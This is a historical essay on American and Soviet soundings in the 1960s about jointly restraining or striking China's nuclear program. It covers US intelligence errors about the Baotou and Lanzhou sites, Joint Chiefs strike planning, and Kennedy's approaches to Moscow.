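# Soundings for joint US–Soviet action against China's nuclear program in the 1960s

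## China, the Soviet Union and the United States before the first approach

Between 1961 and 1964, American officials asked the Soviet Union several times whether it would help stop China from building a nuclear bomb, or at least stand aside while the United States did so. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. In 1969, Soviet officials asked how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear sites, but neither country's approaches led to joint action.

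The Soviet Union was an odd partner for Washington to approach in 1961, because until 1960 it had been supplying China with nuclear equipment, blueprints and instructors.

### Mao's decision and Soviet help

The Communist Party under Mao Zedong had ruled mainland China since 1949, while its defeated Nationalist rivals held Taiwan under American protection. In 1954 and 1955 the two sides fought over small islands in the Taiwan Strait, and the United States threatened China with nuclear attack. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, date Mao's decision to build a bomb to this crisis. He knew he could not match the American arsenal but thought even a few weapons would raise China's standing.

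A party meeting on 15 January 1955 approved a weapons program, code-named 02, soon after prospectors had found promising uranium deposits. In *Between Aid and Restriction*, a study based on Chinese and Russian archives, Shen and Xia (2012) quote Mao telling the meeting that China must succeed now that it had Soviet assistance, and adding, "We can also achieve success even if we do it ourselves."

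When Mao raised the subject of Soviet help with a bomb in October 1954, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev replied that Soviet weapons already protected China and offered a small research reactor instead. Shen and Xia attribute the later change in Soviet policy mainly to Khrushchev's troubles at home, where he was fighting for control of the Soviet party after Stalin's death and wanted Mao's backing. In June 1957 rivals tried to remove him, and Mao took his side. On 15 October 1957 the two governments signed a far more generous agreement, under which the Soviet Union would supply a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, industrial equipment for enriching uranium, and the uranium compound needed to start that equipment up. China gave political support in return, and according to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*, it also publicly supported Soviet disarmament proposals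 until the late 1950s while pushing its own weapons program forward.

The Soviet Union gave China's nuclear program a lot of help, but within limits. A former Chinese vice minister remembered more than 1,000 Soviet specialists in the nuclear ministry, while Russian sources put the number at 640. Those who taught bomb design were ordered not to go beyond a 1951 Soviet design.

Relations soured in the summer of 1958, when China shelled the Nationalist-held island of Jinmen (Quemoy) without consulting Moscow. Khrushchev publicly promised nuclear protection to an ally whose next move he could not predict. A smaller quarrel, over an American Sidewinder missile that had come down unexploded in China, made things worse. The Chinese kept the missile for months, then handed it over with a key part of the homing system missing. Khrushchev decided to withhold the model bomb, which by one Russian account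 was already in sealed railcars under guard. In a letter approved on 20 June 1959, the Soviet leadership told Beijing that delivery would jeopardise the test-ban talks with the United States and Britain, and that the two parties could return to the matter in two years.

Historians disagree about how final this was. Austin Jersild, in the Wilson Center's *Sharing the Bomb among Friends*, calls it the formal abrogation of the agreement. Shen and Xia read it as a warning, and point out that Khrushchev was still sending defence specialists to China that September. The letter's wording favours their reading, but the difference soon disappeared. By 23 August 1960 every Soviet specialist in the Chinese nuclear industry had gone home, taking important blueprints with them. Nine of the 30 nuclear projects Moscow had promised to help build were complete.

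The Chinese gave their first bomb the code name 596, after the year and month of the letter. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the decision a "blunder" because it came too late to stop the program and left Moscow without leverage over it. But some of the American approaches rested on the hope that Moscow could still persuade China to change course.

### Two routes to a bomb, and four sites

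The simplest kind of nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of either uranium-235 or plutonium-239, whose atoms split readily enough to keep an explosive chain reaction going.

Uranium-235 occurs in nature but makes up less than one percent of mined uranium. The uranium route raises that share to about 90 percent. A chemical plant first turns purified uranium into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when gently heated. A gaseous diffusion plant then pumps the gas against porous membranes, which molecules containing the lighter uranium-235 pass through slightly more often than the rest. Each pass raises the share of uranium-235 by almost nothing, so the plant repeats the step through a long chain of stages called a cascade. This takes an enormous building and a great deal of electricity. According to Zhang (2017), in *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile*, the cost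 at first deterred the Chinese, who asked Moscow for such a plant only in 1956, during talks about the rest of the industry.

Plutonium has to be made in a reactor. Some of the common uranium-238 in rods of natural uranium absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the used rods and separates the plutonium chemically. A bomb needs considerably less plutonium than enriched uranium. The earlier nuclear powers had relied on plutonium for their first bombs, and American analysts wrongly assumed that China would too.

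China had started on both routes, and the Soviet departure determined which came first. According to China's official nuclear history, available in English as the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), the enrichment plant was basically complete at that point, with most of its equipment in place. At the reactor, workers had dug the foundation and poured a concrete base. So the ministry in charge stopped work on the reactor and put everything into uranium.

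China still lacked the uranium hexafluoride that Moscow had promised. Chemists at an institute in a Beijing suburb made the first supply on an improvised line built around two simple stoves, each two metres high. Zhang reports that they had produced 18.5 tons by October 1963.

Four other places recur in the story:

- Lanzhou, on the Yellow River in Gansu province, was the home of the enrichment plant, which went up on a plot first intended for an aircraft factory. It produced its first weapon-grade uranium on 14 January 1964. Without it there would have been no test that year.
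- Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, had a fuel plant that began production in December 1962, according to the nuclear-industry site atomic-energy.ru. It made fuel rods for the reactor and uranium tetrafluoride, the compound one step short of the hexafluoride. It handled neither highly enriched uranium nor separated plutonium.
- Jiuquan was a complex in the Gobi Desert, near the city of Yumenzhen by the account in *China's Historical Plutonium Production* (2021). People associate it with plutonium, since it was the site of the unfinished reactor, but it served both routes. A larger hexafluoride plant opened there in November 1963, and a workshop there made the uranium core of the first bomb in May 1964. The reactor did not start up until October 1966. The Wisconsin Project's *China* also lists Jiuquan as a place where workers assemble warheads.
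- Lop Nur, in the far northwestern region of Xinjiang, is a dried-up salt lake. China established its test base there on 16 October 1959, as Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Behind the bamboo curtain* (2020) records, five years to the day before the first explosion.

### The split

Soviet nuclear aid to China ended because of a wider quarrel between the two countries. Historians call the breakdown of their alliance, from the late 1950s on, the Sino-Soviet split. The split has no single date, which is partly why American officials had trouble judging how deep it was.

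China and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty of alliance in February 1950. If a third country invaded one of them, the other was to "render assistance with all means at its disposal". After Stalin died in 1953, Soviet leaders began to speak of "peaceful coexistence" with the West. Jersild finds that the Chinese were suspicious of this from the start. They wanted steady opposition to the United States, which stood between them and Taiwan.

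Nuclear war was a second point of difference. At a conference of communist parties in Moscow in November 1957, Mao said that if half of mankind died in such a war, the other half would remain and the world would become socialist. The speech shocked Khrushchev, but Shen and Xia find that it did not harm Soviet aid, which increased over the following year. The damage came instead from the shelling of Jinmen and from disputes over a joint radio station and a joint submarine fleet.

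China and the Soviet Union then grew apart over arms control, the subject that interested Washington. In 1958 the Soviet Union asked China to support a ban on making and testing nuclear weapons, and got no reply. When it asked in 1959 what China thought about the spread of nuclear weapons, the Chinese answered curtly that they expected the promised equipment for making the "final products".

By 1961 the split was visible enough that President John F. Kennedy wondered whether the United States and the Soviet Union might restrain China together. But the 1950 treaty was still in force, and Soviet leaders had not given up on repairing the alliance. In 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought on the border, and Tong Zhao recounts in China Books Review that Mao worried about a Soviet nuclear strike.

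### Germany and the multilateral force

Moscow worried about West Germany acquiring nuclear weapons, much as Washington worried about China. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, in a war that killed more than 20 million Soviet citizens. West Germany had since rearmed inside NATO and did not accept Germany's postwar eastern borders. With nuclear weapons, it might one day press its territorial claims from a much stronger position.

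An American plan for a multilateral force, or MLF, bore directly on this fear. The MLF was a proposed fleet of missile-carrying ships under NATO control, with crews drawn from several member states. It was a response to West European governments, above all West Germany's, which disliked having no say over the American nuclear weapons stationed in Europe. American officials presented it as a way to keep West Germany from wanting its own bomb, since Washington would keep a veto over firing. Soviet officials saw it as the first step towards giving West Germany one. After China's first nuclear test, a Chinese official called the force "precisely nuclear proliferation", in a text that Shen and Xia reproduce.

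The MLF therefore made it awkward for Washington to ask Moscow for help in keeping the bomb from others, but it was also something Washington could trade. W. Averell Harriman, a senior American diplomat and former ambassador to Moscow, wrote to Kennedy in January 1963 that a shared interest in keeping nuclear weapons from Germany and China could support US–Soviet cooperation. Burr and Richelson published his letter in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001). William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, said in a 1964 interview that Kennedy had been willing to give up the MLF altogether in return for Soviet cooperation against China.

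### Soundings, and the ladder of cooperation

Most of the approaches were soundings, which are informal, deniable questions that one government puts to another to learn how it would react to a proposal or an action. An official raises the matter over lunch or during some other negotiation, perhaps as his own idea. If the other side reacts badly, both can act as though nobody had asked. But the answer is not binding either, and an evasive reply may mean no, not yet, or that the person asked had no instructions.

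In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, drew up measures ranging from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attack on China's weapons facilities, and concluded that the "best means" lay in acting jointly with the Soviet Union. The requests a government could make of a partner can be separated into five levels, from least to most demanding, since a partner who would accept one might refuse the next.

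1. Exchanging views. Officials compare notes on when China might test and what would follow. The partner has only to talk, but for Moscow this meant talking about an ally behind its back. If word got out, China would have evidence of what people then called collusion, a secret US–Soviet understanding at its expense.
2. Joint diplomatic pressure. Both powers urge China to sign a test ban or to halt its work. The partner must settle on a common demand and stand beside its main rival in making it. It does not have to threaten anything.
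3. A joint warning. The two powers add a consequence if China goes ahead. Now the partner must be prepared to carry out the threat, because a Chinese test would force both of them to act or to back down in public.
4. Acquiescence in the other's strike. One power carries out a preventive strike, meaning an attack to stop a capability before it exists or matures, and the other neither helps, opposes nor retaliates. Foster remembered Kennedy thinking aloud about this in both directions: "maybe we could do it, or maybe the Soviet Union could do it". The partner has nothing to do, but if the bombers were American, Moscow would have to ignore its treaty with China. The attacker, for its part, has to trust a promise of inaction that it cannot test until its aircraft are on their way.
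5. A joint strike. Both powers attack. The partner must share targets and intelligence, agree on timing, and accept its part of the blame and of any Chinese retaliation. In exchange, neither power can pose afterwards as China's defender.

The options are ordered by how much they would harm China, but a more harmful option is not always harder for the partner to accept. A government might well find it easier to stay silent about a strike than to sign a public threat.

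The main approaches, with the people who made them, were these:

- June 1961, Vienna: Kennedy to Khrushchev.
- May 1963, Washington: McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security assistant, to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.
- July 1963, Moscow: Harriman to Khrushchev, during the test-ban negotiations.
- September 1964, Washington: Bundy, by then serving President Lyndon B. Johnson, to Dobrynin.
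- August 1969, Washington: a Soviet embassy official to a State Department official.

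## What Washington knew about the Chinese sites and how it could have attacked them

By the spring of 1964, American planners had two targets for a US or joint US–Soviet attack on China's nuclear program, the plants at Baotou and Lanzhou, but US analysts had misunderstood both.

### Pictures from Taiwan and from orbit

When Kennedy took office in January 1961, the United States was mostly guessing about China's nuclear program. Beijing announced nothing and disguised its plants with code names and dull titles, such as Plant 404 for Jiuquan. Spies and intercepted messages had yielded little. The sites were so far inland that the U-2, the high-altitude spy plane of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), could barely reach them from its bases. Washington's photographs of Lanzhou dated from September 1959.

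Coverage then improved quickly. From 1961 Chinese Nationalist pilots flew U-2s over the mainland from Taiwan, but only rarely because the flights were dangerous. CORONA, the main American spy satellite program, had completed only two successful missions by December 1960. Burr and Richelson count twenty-four more between January 1961 and June 1963, with better cameras and more film. One satellite photographed Lop Nur in December 1961, but nobody in Washington recognised it as a future test site.

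In the April 1962 estimate, available as the State Department's *Chinese Communist Advanced Weapons Capabilities* (1962), analysts admitted to "numerous important gaps and apparent inconsistencies" in their evidence. They thought China could just possibly test in early 1963 but would more likely do so later, perhaps by several years. By the end of 1962 the Air Force was correctly forecasting a test in 1963 or 1964, though in February 1961 its estimators had suggested that China might test by the end of that year.

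In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy told CIA director John McCone that Cuba and the Chinese bomb were foremost in Kennedy's mind. McCone admitted that his agency knew very little for certain. Two months later a U-2 from Taiwan photographed a heavily guarded installation at Baotou.

### How the analysts got the date wrong

US analysts first went wrong by guessing, reasonably, that China would start with plutonium, as the earlier nuclear powers had. So when they concluded in 1960 that China was producing uranium and probably building plants to turn it into metal, they took this as preparation for making plutonium, because uranium metal can fuel a reactor. They noted that the first stages of uranium processing could also supply an enrichment plant, but gave this little weight.

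Analysts then mistook the fuel plant at Baotou, photographed by a U-2, for the missing reactor, apparently because it resembled a French plutonium site. The estimate of 24 July 1963, available as the State Department's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963), described a small air-cooled reactor of about 30 megawatts, with workshops beside it for separating plutonium and shaping metal. The analysts reasoned that China had picked this type for its simplicity, and that design data had been public since 1955. They knew of no Soviet work on such reactors. That might have made them doubt the identification, since they could see that the plant at Lanzhou followed Soviet designs.

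The analysts used the supposed reactor to estimate when China could first test a nuclear device. They thought the reactor could not have started up before early 1962. The fuel would need a year in the reactor, and cooling it, extracting the plutonium and making a device would take another 9 to 12 months. The first test could therefore come in early 1964 at the earliest, or in late 1964 or 1965 if the Chinese ran into a normal number of difficulties.

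The estimate gave 1966 as the earliest date for weapon-grade uranium from Lanzhou, and 1968 or 1969 as more likely. One reason was that the hydroelectric station meant to supply the plant was far from finished, with only two of a probable 38 transformers in place. The analysts also believed that enriching uranium to weapon grade would take at least twice the floor space of the main building. Officials at the American arms control agency thought the building could hold about 1,800 compressor stages and that 4,000 were needed. Lanzhou produced weapon-grade uranium in January 1964, less than six months after the estimate.

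Washington believed that a reactor would supply plutonium for China's first bomb, so it did not need Lanzhou to account for the bomb. This belief probably made it seem less urgent to check the judgment about floor space, though it did not cause the original mistake. The intelligence services of Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader on Taiwan, believed Lanzhou was active during 1963, but Burr and Richelson find no sign that anyone in Washington took them seriously.

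The July estimate warned that China might have a second reactor that the cameras had missed, in which case it could test "at any time". This warning was also about plutonium. The published dates were earlier than many of the participants privately expected. In *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, Burr (2014) describes a note in which Richard Ewing, a State Department intelligence officer, called the draft "the most optimistic plausible view" of Chinese progress and reported that most of the agencies' representatives expected the Chinese to go more slowly.

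The error mattered most in August 1964. New CORONA pictures of Lop Nur showed a tower and sites for instruments, and the analysts concluded that China could be ready to test there within two months. Yet on 26 August they predicted that it would not test until after the end of the year, because they believed it lacked the fissile material. They now thought the Baotou reactor had started only in early 1964, and they allowed eighteen to twenty-four months from start-up to a finished device, which made mid-1965 the earliest date. They recognized that this fitted badly with the tower, since it made little sense to leave delicate instruments in a desert for a year. They attributed the mismatch to Lop Nur's remoteness and to uneven progress in different parts of the program.

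Several people told the CIA's analysts that they were wrong to expect no Chinese test before 1965. Albert and Richard Latter, two prominent nuclear advisers, complained to the CIA's head of science that the analysts should not have assumed the bomb would use plutonium. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, doubted that China would build a test tower without a bomb to test on it. He had also read an agent's report that the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, had told the leader of Mali to expect a test in October. On 11 September Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, said that China could test at almost any time. The analysts answered that the weight of evidence still pointed to a date after 1964, unless China had "an undiscovered reactor". On 15 October, the day before China tested, they changed their estimate and wrote that a test could come at any time and would probably come within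 six to eight months.

American aircraft collected debris from the explosion. Burr explains in *The Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program* (2000) that sound and earth tremors help measure a bomb's force, but only chemical analysis of the fallout shows what fuelled it. The analysis found uranium-235. State Department analysts still could not work out where China had got enough of it, and found it "difficult to imagine" that Moscow had supplied it. In December, a U-2 with infrared equipment confirmed that the plant at Lanzhou was running.

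These mistakes were serious for anyone planning a strike. Bombing Lanzhou in 1963 would have prevented the test of October 1964, but officials who thought the plant was years from completion had no reason to hurry. By May 1964 the uranium core of the first bomb existed at Jiuquan, and destroying both known targets would no longer have stopped the test. Bombing Baotou alone would have deprived China of a supplier of uranium compounds without reducing its plutonium production.

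### The Joint Chiefs and the air plan

In February 1963 Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, asked the Joint Chiefs how "persuasion, pressure, or coercion" might bring China to sign a test ban. Their study of 29 April listed both inducements and forcible measures. The inducements included more trade, food aid and membership of international organisations. The forcible measures began with sabotage, infiltration or invasion by the Nationalists, followed by a naval blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea to put pressure on China's border, conventional air attacks on the nuclear plants, and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon on one selected target.

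General Curtis LeMay, a former commander of the American nuclear bomber force who signed the covering memorandum, called it "unrealistic to use overt military force" for this purpose. Force might make China sign the treaty, but it would not guarantee that China kept it. A blockade or attack by the United States alone also carried a strong chance of retaliation and escalation, and would be hard to justify to other countries.

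The Chiefs judged the same measures more promising with Soviet participation, or at least Soviet approval. They wrote that Moscow's help with air strikes on the nuclear plants might determine whether the attack led to a wider war or to "quick acquiescence by the Chicoms" (Chinese Communists). Presumably they thought China would not dare to widen the war without an ally. But they doubted that Moscow would be interested. Burr and Richelson think the Chiefs also misjudged the Sino-Soviet split, since they assumed Moscow had more influence in Beijing than Washington did.

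On 31 July 1963, days after Khrushchev had deflected Harriman's questions in Moscow, William Bundy, a senior Pentagon official and McGeorge Bundy's brother, asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan for a conventional attack that would cause the "severest impact and delay" to the Chinese program. Their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, was not satisfied with an air plan from early November. In mid-December the Chiefs delivered a plan that they expected to do severe damage, but it would require a large number of sorties (single flights by single aircraft).

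The number of aircraft required was a drawback. Kennedy had mused about using "an anonymous airplane," but nobody could disguise a fleet of bombers. The bombers would also have to fly deep into China to reach their targets, and the State Department planner Robert Johnson warned in 1964 that leaders in Beijing or Moscow could easily take such a force for the start of a general war. A smaller raid would avoid some of these problems but might leave plants that the Chinese could repair. The Chiefs proposed looking at a nuclear attack on the same sites, which would have needed far fewer aircraft. Burr and Richelson have no doubt that officials disregarded the suggestion.

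### Commandos from Taiwan

In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son and the head of his security services, came to Washington at McCone's invitation and proposed that Nationalist commandos attack the nuclear sites, with the United States providing "transportation and technical assistance". McGeorge Bundy told him on 10 September that Washington was "very interested in whether something could be planned", but that the idea needed the "most careful study". Bundy did not want to start a major war or push Beijing back towards Moscow.

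Kennedy met Chiang the next day and was more sceptical than his own talk of anonymous aircraft might suggest. He asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou without being shot down. Chiang replied that CIA officials had called the operation feasible the day before. But Kennedy had approved the failed Bay of Pigs landing by CIA-trained Cuban exiles in 1961, and he wanted no more operations "based more on hope than on realistic appraisals". He wanted better intelligence from the mainland first.

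McCone and Chiang nevertheless set up a joint group to study raids, agreeing that top officials on both sides would have to approve any operation. At the Pentagon, Taylor sent the other Joint Chiefs a paper on 18 November about delaying the Chinese program, under the agenda title "Unconventional Warfare Program BRAVO". In December William Bundy wrote that he was not sure anything was "really feasible", and suggested that the government's committee on covert action look into it.

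That autumn a Nationalist pilot also tried and failed to fly a U-2 with an infrared camera over Baotou. The planners wanted to know whether the reactor they believed was there was running, because they would not attack one that was. Baotou was actually a fuel plant with no working reactor. If the flight had succeeded, its images would have shown no reactor running, and the planners might have concluded that they could raid the site.

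### Robert Johnson on the threat

Despite this planning, no civilian official had analysed in any detail what a strike would achieve. Officials had given more thought to the bomb itself. Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's Policy Planning Council, had finished a study of it of more than 200 pages in June 1963 and circulated a shorter version in October.

In *A Chinese Communist Nuclear Detonation and Nuclear Capability*, Johnson (1963) started from the "great asymmetry" between the United States and China. American nuclear forces could destroy China as a functioning state, while Chinese forces would be unable to reach the United States for many years. A Chinese nuclear first strike would invite that destruction, so Johnson thought first use "exceedingly unlikely" unless the mainland came under serious attack.

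Johnson even expected the bomb to make China more careful. China's first bombers and missiles would be easy to destroy on the ground, and its leaders would have to assume that these weapons gave the United States another reason to strike the mainland in a crisis. He tested his view against war scenarios from RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. Even if China had a hundred weapons and attacked first, somewhat enlarged American nuclear forces in the Pacific could destroy enough of the remaining weapons to end the threat to the American position there. China's past conduct also suggested caution, since Beijing urged Moscow to be militant but used its own forces prudently.

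Johnson did expect political trouble. He thought China would blur the difference between a single test and a usable arsenal, and would try limited military pressure to find out whether the bomb would deter a response. He looked closely at the small Nationalist-held islands off the Chinese coast, which Washington had only an ambiguous commitment to defend, one that many of its European allies did not support. He recommended reassuring Asian governments and reacting quietly to a test, so as not to inflate its importance.

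The study impressed Secretary of State Dean Rusk. Robert Komer, of the White House staff, told McGeorge Bundy that if China stayed "basically cautious", there was "less incentive for us" to attack. Kennedy probably never saw the study. In a paper of the same month, Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a State Department official, went further than Johnson and argued that a modest Chinese force might suit the United States if it threatened the Soviet Union and could not reach America. If he was right, Washington had little reason to help Moscow get rid of it. Other officials stayed alarmed. Burr reports that in October 1964 the Pentagon's international security office still wrote that by 1980 a serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans.

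### Johnson on the attack

Johnson finished his second study on 14 April 1964, after consulting the Pentagon, the CIA and the arms control agency. In this one, Johnson (1964), in *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*, considered four methods of attack:

- American bombing without nuclear weapons. He assumed that it could put the known plants out of action. Wrecking them so thoroughly that China would have to start again from scratch would take a relatively heavy attack.
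- Nationalist bombing. The Nationalists had no significant bomber force, so everyone would know who had supplied the aircraft.
- Sabotage by agents already in China. The United States had no suitable agents there.
- Nationalist sabotage teams dropped from the air. A hundred men might overwhelm the guards at a plant and damage it before the Chinese killed them. They could disable key parts but would struggle to destroy the whole. Every plant would need its own team at the same moment, because after the first raid the Chinese would reinforce the rest.

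Johnson thought the airborne team was the most politically feasible option, though he was not sure it would succeed. The Chinese might conceal the raid and make superficial repairs, so photographs would not show whether the plant still worked.

Johnson estimated that a successful attack would stop production for "perhaps four to five" years at best. China would rebuild, and Washington would then have to decide whether to attack again in worse conditions. A more lasting result would require destroying the laboratories and probably killing the scientists and engineers. Laboratories look like other buildings from the air, and Johnson thought such an attack would be even harder to justify.

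He also doubted that American planners knew all the targets. His list had the "plutonium production reactor" at Baotou and the "incomplete" plant at Lanzhou, which by then had been making weapon-grade uranium for three months. He knew that two other areas might hold plutonium facilities, and that even full photographic coverage of China would not guarantee that analysts had spotted everything. If the Chinese still tested a bomb after an attack, the United States would have borne the consequences of attacking and gained little.

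Johnson did not expect China to answer a conventional raid with nuclear weapons. He worried more that China might bomb Taiwan, in which case Washington would have to either hit back and take further political damage or do nothing and let down an ally.

Timing was also a problem. An early attack would be easier, because once China had a stockpile the Americans would have to attack airfields and missile sites too. But before a test China would have done nothing that other governments would accept as grounds for bombing it, and after one they would come to see it as an established nuclear power, like France. Johnson found no justification in arms control. France would probably stay out of the necessary agreements, and Moscow would then refuse to single out China. Even a treaty with economic sanctions would not authorize one country to bomb another. Unless it responded to major Chinese aggression,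 an attack would look provocative, and Chinese propaganda could present it as a racist effort to keep non-white countries weak. It would also contradict Washington's campaign to persuade Asians that a Chinese bomb did not matter much.

At the outset he ruled out any strike that was "simply a power play", whether by the United States alone or together with the Soviet Union, as too damaging politically. Soviet consent alone would therefore not have been enough for him. For an attack justified on arms-control grounds, he did think that consent necessary, and he wanted "quite clear indications" beforehand that Moscow would stand aside. He expected Soviet forces to stay out if the Americans bombed only the nuclear plants and used no nuclear weapons, but he thought Soviet leaders "very unlikely" to tell Washington so in advance.

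Johnson concluded that a Chinese bomb was not dangerous enough to justify "great political costs or high military risks". He preferred that any US action be a response to Chinese aggression. McGeorge Bundy remained more alarmed. Six days after Johnson finished, Bundy and a colleague complained that a summary of Johnson's view of the threat "defused the issue too much".

### Rathjens's criticism

George Rathjens, of the arms control agency, reopened the question two months after China's test. He was working for a presidential committee on nuclear proliferation led by Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense. In *Destruction of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, Rathjens (1964) challenged few of Johnson's findings about feasibility but disputed his account of the danger.

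Johnson had compared the total strength of the two countries. Rathjens replied that nuclear weapons make such comparisons misleading, because a weak country with a modest arsenal can do unacceptable damage to a strong one. He added that Americans would probably mind losing their two or three largest cities more than China's leaders would mind losing theirs. He also thought Johnson had given no weight to the example a strike would set for other countries considering a bomb. Reactions to the test, he thought, suggested that Johnson had underrated its political effects.

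The point about cities is a good one, and Johnson had not fully answered it. He had granted that Washington might be unwilling to risk such damage over marginal issues, but argued that China would not dare to strike first. An American president who was not sure of that might still hold back in a crisis. But Rathjens put the danger more than ten years away, and a strike would delay it by only four or five. To prevent it, the United States would have had to keep bombing or use the delay to change Chinese policy, and he proposed neither.

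Rathjens fairly complained that the April study had left out proliferation. Johnson had partly corrected this by June 1964, when he wrote that destroying the Chinese plants would remove the "immediate incentive" for an Indian bomb and perhaps a Japanese one, though he still thought the costs too high. After the Chinese test, intelligence reports suggested that the leaders of both India and Japan were considering nuclear weapons, which strengthens Rathjens's case. His remark about reactions to the test is weaker, because American officials found "no panic" in East Asia outside Taiwan.

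Rathjens asked only that Washington study a strike further, or at least explore the idea with the Soviet Union. Gilpatric was interested in rolling back the Chinese program, but other members of his committee opposed this, and their January 1965 report did not recommend an attack.

Johnson had written that the location of the critical plants was uncertain. Rathjens added, in brackets and marked as his own remark, that Soviet cooperation "might help in this". It surely would have, because Soviet specialists had helped to plan the plutonium complex at Jiuquan, which the United States did not find in reconnaissance photographs until 1964.

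## Kennedy's approaches to Moscow, 1961 to 1963

Kennedy first looked for Soviet help against the Chinese bomb in June 1961, three and a half years before Rathjens suggested it. Over the next two years he and his officials raised the subject with Soviet leaders and diplomats in Vienna, Washington and Moscow. None of the Soviets agreed to act against China's program, and most would hardly discuss it.

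### Vienna, June 1961

Kennedy and Khrushchev held their only summit in Vienna in June 1961. Burr and Richelson report that Kennedy had begun to wonder whether the split between Moscow and Beijing would let him and Khrushchev restrain China together, and that he raised the problem of a nuclear China at the summit. Khrushchev was far from accepting that the split was permanent, and he showed no interest.

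Their account is only a couple of sentences long, draws on earlier work by the historian Gordon Chang, and quotes neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev. Kennedy may have only mentioned China to see how Khrushchev reacted. Burr and Richelson seem to agree, since they suggest that McGeorge Bundy, two years later, may have been the first senior American to raise the idea of cooperation directly with the Soviets.

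In August 1962 Moscow responded favourably to an American proposal for a non-proliferation agreement, under which the nuclear powers would not help other states to get the bomb. Both Secretary of State Rusk and the Chinese saw China as one of its targets. Moscow privately told Beijing about the talks, and Beijing protested on 3 September, in October and the following June. Thomas Hughes, head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, took these dates from a Chinese government statement for his memorandum to Rusk, *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability* (1963). Soviet leaders already knew from these protests that China would object even to an agreement that did not name it.

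### A test ban aimed at China

By January 1963 Kennedy was pushing harder. Walt Rostow, who ran the State Department's Policy Planning Council, later recalled that the president thought a Chinese test likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". On 10 January Bundy told McCone that the Chinese bomb was one of Kennedy's two main worries and that it "would so upset the world political scene" as to be intolerable. He said the United States should be "prepared to take some form of action" unless the Chinese agreed to stop. Bundy did not specify the action in the passage that Burr and Richelson quote, and they found no declassified trace of any planning that McCone began in response.

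On 22 January 1963 Kennedy spoke without notes to the National Security Council and other officials. The test ban was one subject among many, and the records differ on how much weight he gave China. In the version that Burr and Richelson quote, Kennedy called halting or delaying the Chinese bomb "our primary purpose" in the negotiations. He believed the Russians were as interested as he was in using an agreement to put pressure on Beijing. In the State Department's more tentative *Notes on Remarks of President Kennedy, January 22* (1963), he "thought a test ban agreement might produce pressure" against a Chinese bomb. In General Maxwell Taylor's *Memorandum for the Record Prepared by Gen. Taylor, January 22*, he hoped for the same effect and said that a ban "might be worthwhile" if it had that potential.

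Whichever version is most accurate, Kennedy wanted the test ban partly as a tool against China. In these passages he talked about pressure and delay, not force. Taylor also noted that the United States would lift the ban if China started testing. Rusk had told Japan's foreign minister in December that a Chinese test would "destroy" a test-ban treaty. If a Chinese test would end the treaty, Washington had one more reason to prevent it.

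Harriman brought up force a day after Kennedy spoke. In his letter proposing an understanding with Moscow on Germany and China, he told the president that together the two powers "could compel China to stop nuclear development" by "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary". Harriman alluded to his own conversations with Soviet diplomats, which apparently left him with the impression that Moscow thought a test ban could be turned against China. He may have understood them correctly, but interest in using a treaty to embarrass Beijing did not amount to agreement to threaten it with military force.

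### Bundy's lunch with Dobrynin

The Joint Chiefs doubted in their April study that Moscow would be interested in acting with the United States, but the White House approached the Soviets anyway. Bundy had lunch with Dobrynin on 17 May 1963 and suggested only a "private and serious exchange of views" on the Chinese nuclear problem.

Dobrynin answered that the MLF, the proposed NATO missile fleet, "did not make it easier for the Soviet Government" to deal with China's nuclear ambitions. This was a familiar Soviet grievance. In a formal note of 8 April, which Hughes quotes, Moscow had warned that if the Western powers began spreading nuclear arms, it would take measures to protect itself and its allies. Bundy replied that the MLF served Soviet interests as well, because it would bind West Germany more closely to NATO and discourage any "adventurous notions" there. Dobrynin still refused to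 discuss China.

Burr and Richelson call this a rebuff, but an optimist in Washington could also have taken it to mean that Moscow might discuss China if the MLF were dropped. Dobrynin did not promise that, however, and he may have talked about the MLF because he had no instructions on so delicate a matter as China.

### What to ask for and what to offer

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June, Kennedy announced that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would soon hold high-level talks in Moscow on a test ban. He chose Harriman to lead the American side. Officials then argued about what else Harriman should raise there.

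Arthur Barber, one of Nitze's assistants at the Pentagon, went furthest. His paper "Aborting the CHICOM Nuclear Capability", from a briefing book of about 12 June, assumed that the United States and the Soviet Union would cooperate. It listed a series of joint moves, beginning with "political persuasion", with Moscow in the lead, and ending with "jointly conducted U.S.-Soviet air strikes" on a "minimum complex" of Chinese installations. Barber believed that Moscow would never support joint measures against the Chinese sites unless Washington dropped or substantially changed the MLF.

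Barber also had a motive that had little to do with China. The Joint Chiefs opposed a comprehensive test ban, which would have stopped underground tests too, and a Senate committee had backed their objections. According to William Smith of the National Security Council staff, in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, Barber liked a non-proliferation pact "as a vehicle to get the government off the comprehensive test ban wicket". The Pentagon wanted Harriman to push such a pact, "with inducements and sanctions". Because Barber hoped the pact would replace the test ban, he had good reason to describe how much it could achieve against China. The paper is therefore weaker evidence of a serious plan than its last step suggests. There is no sign that anyone proposed joint air strikes to a Soviet official.

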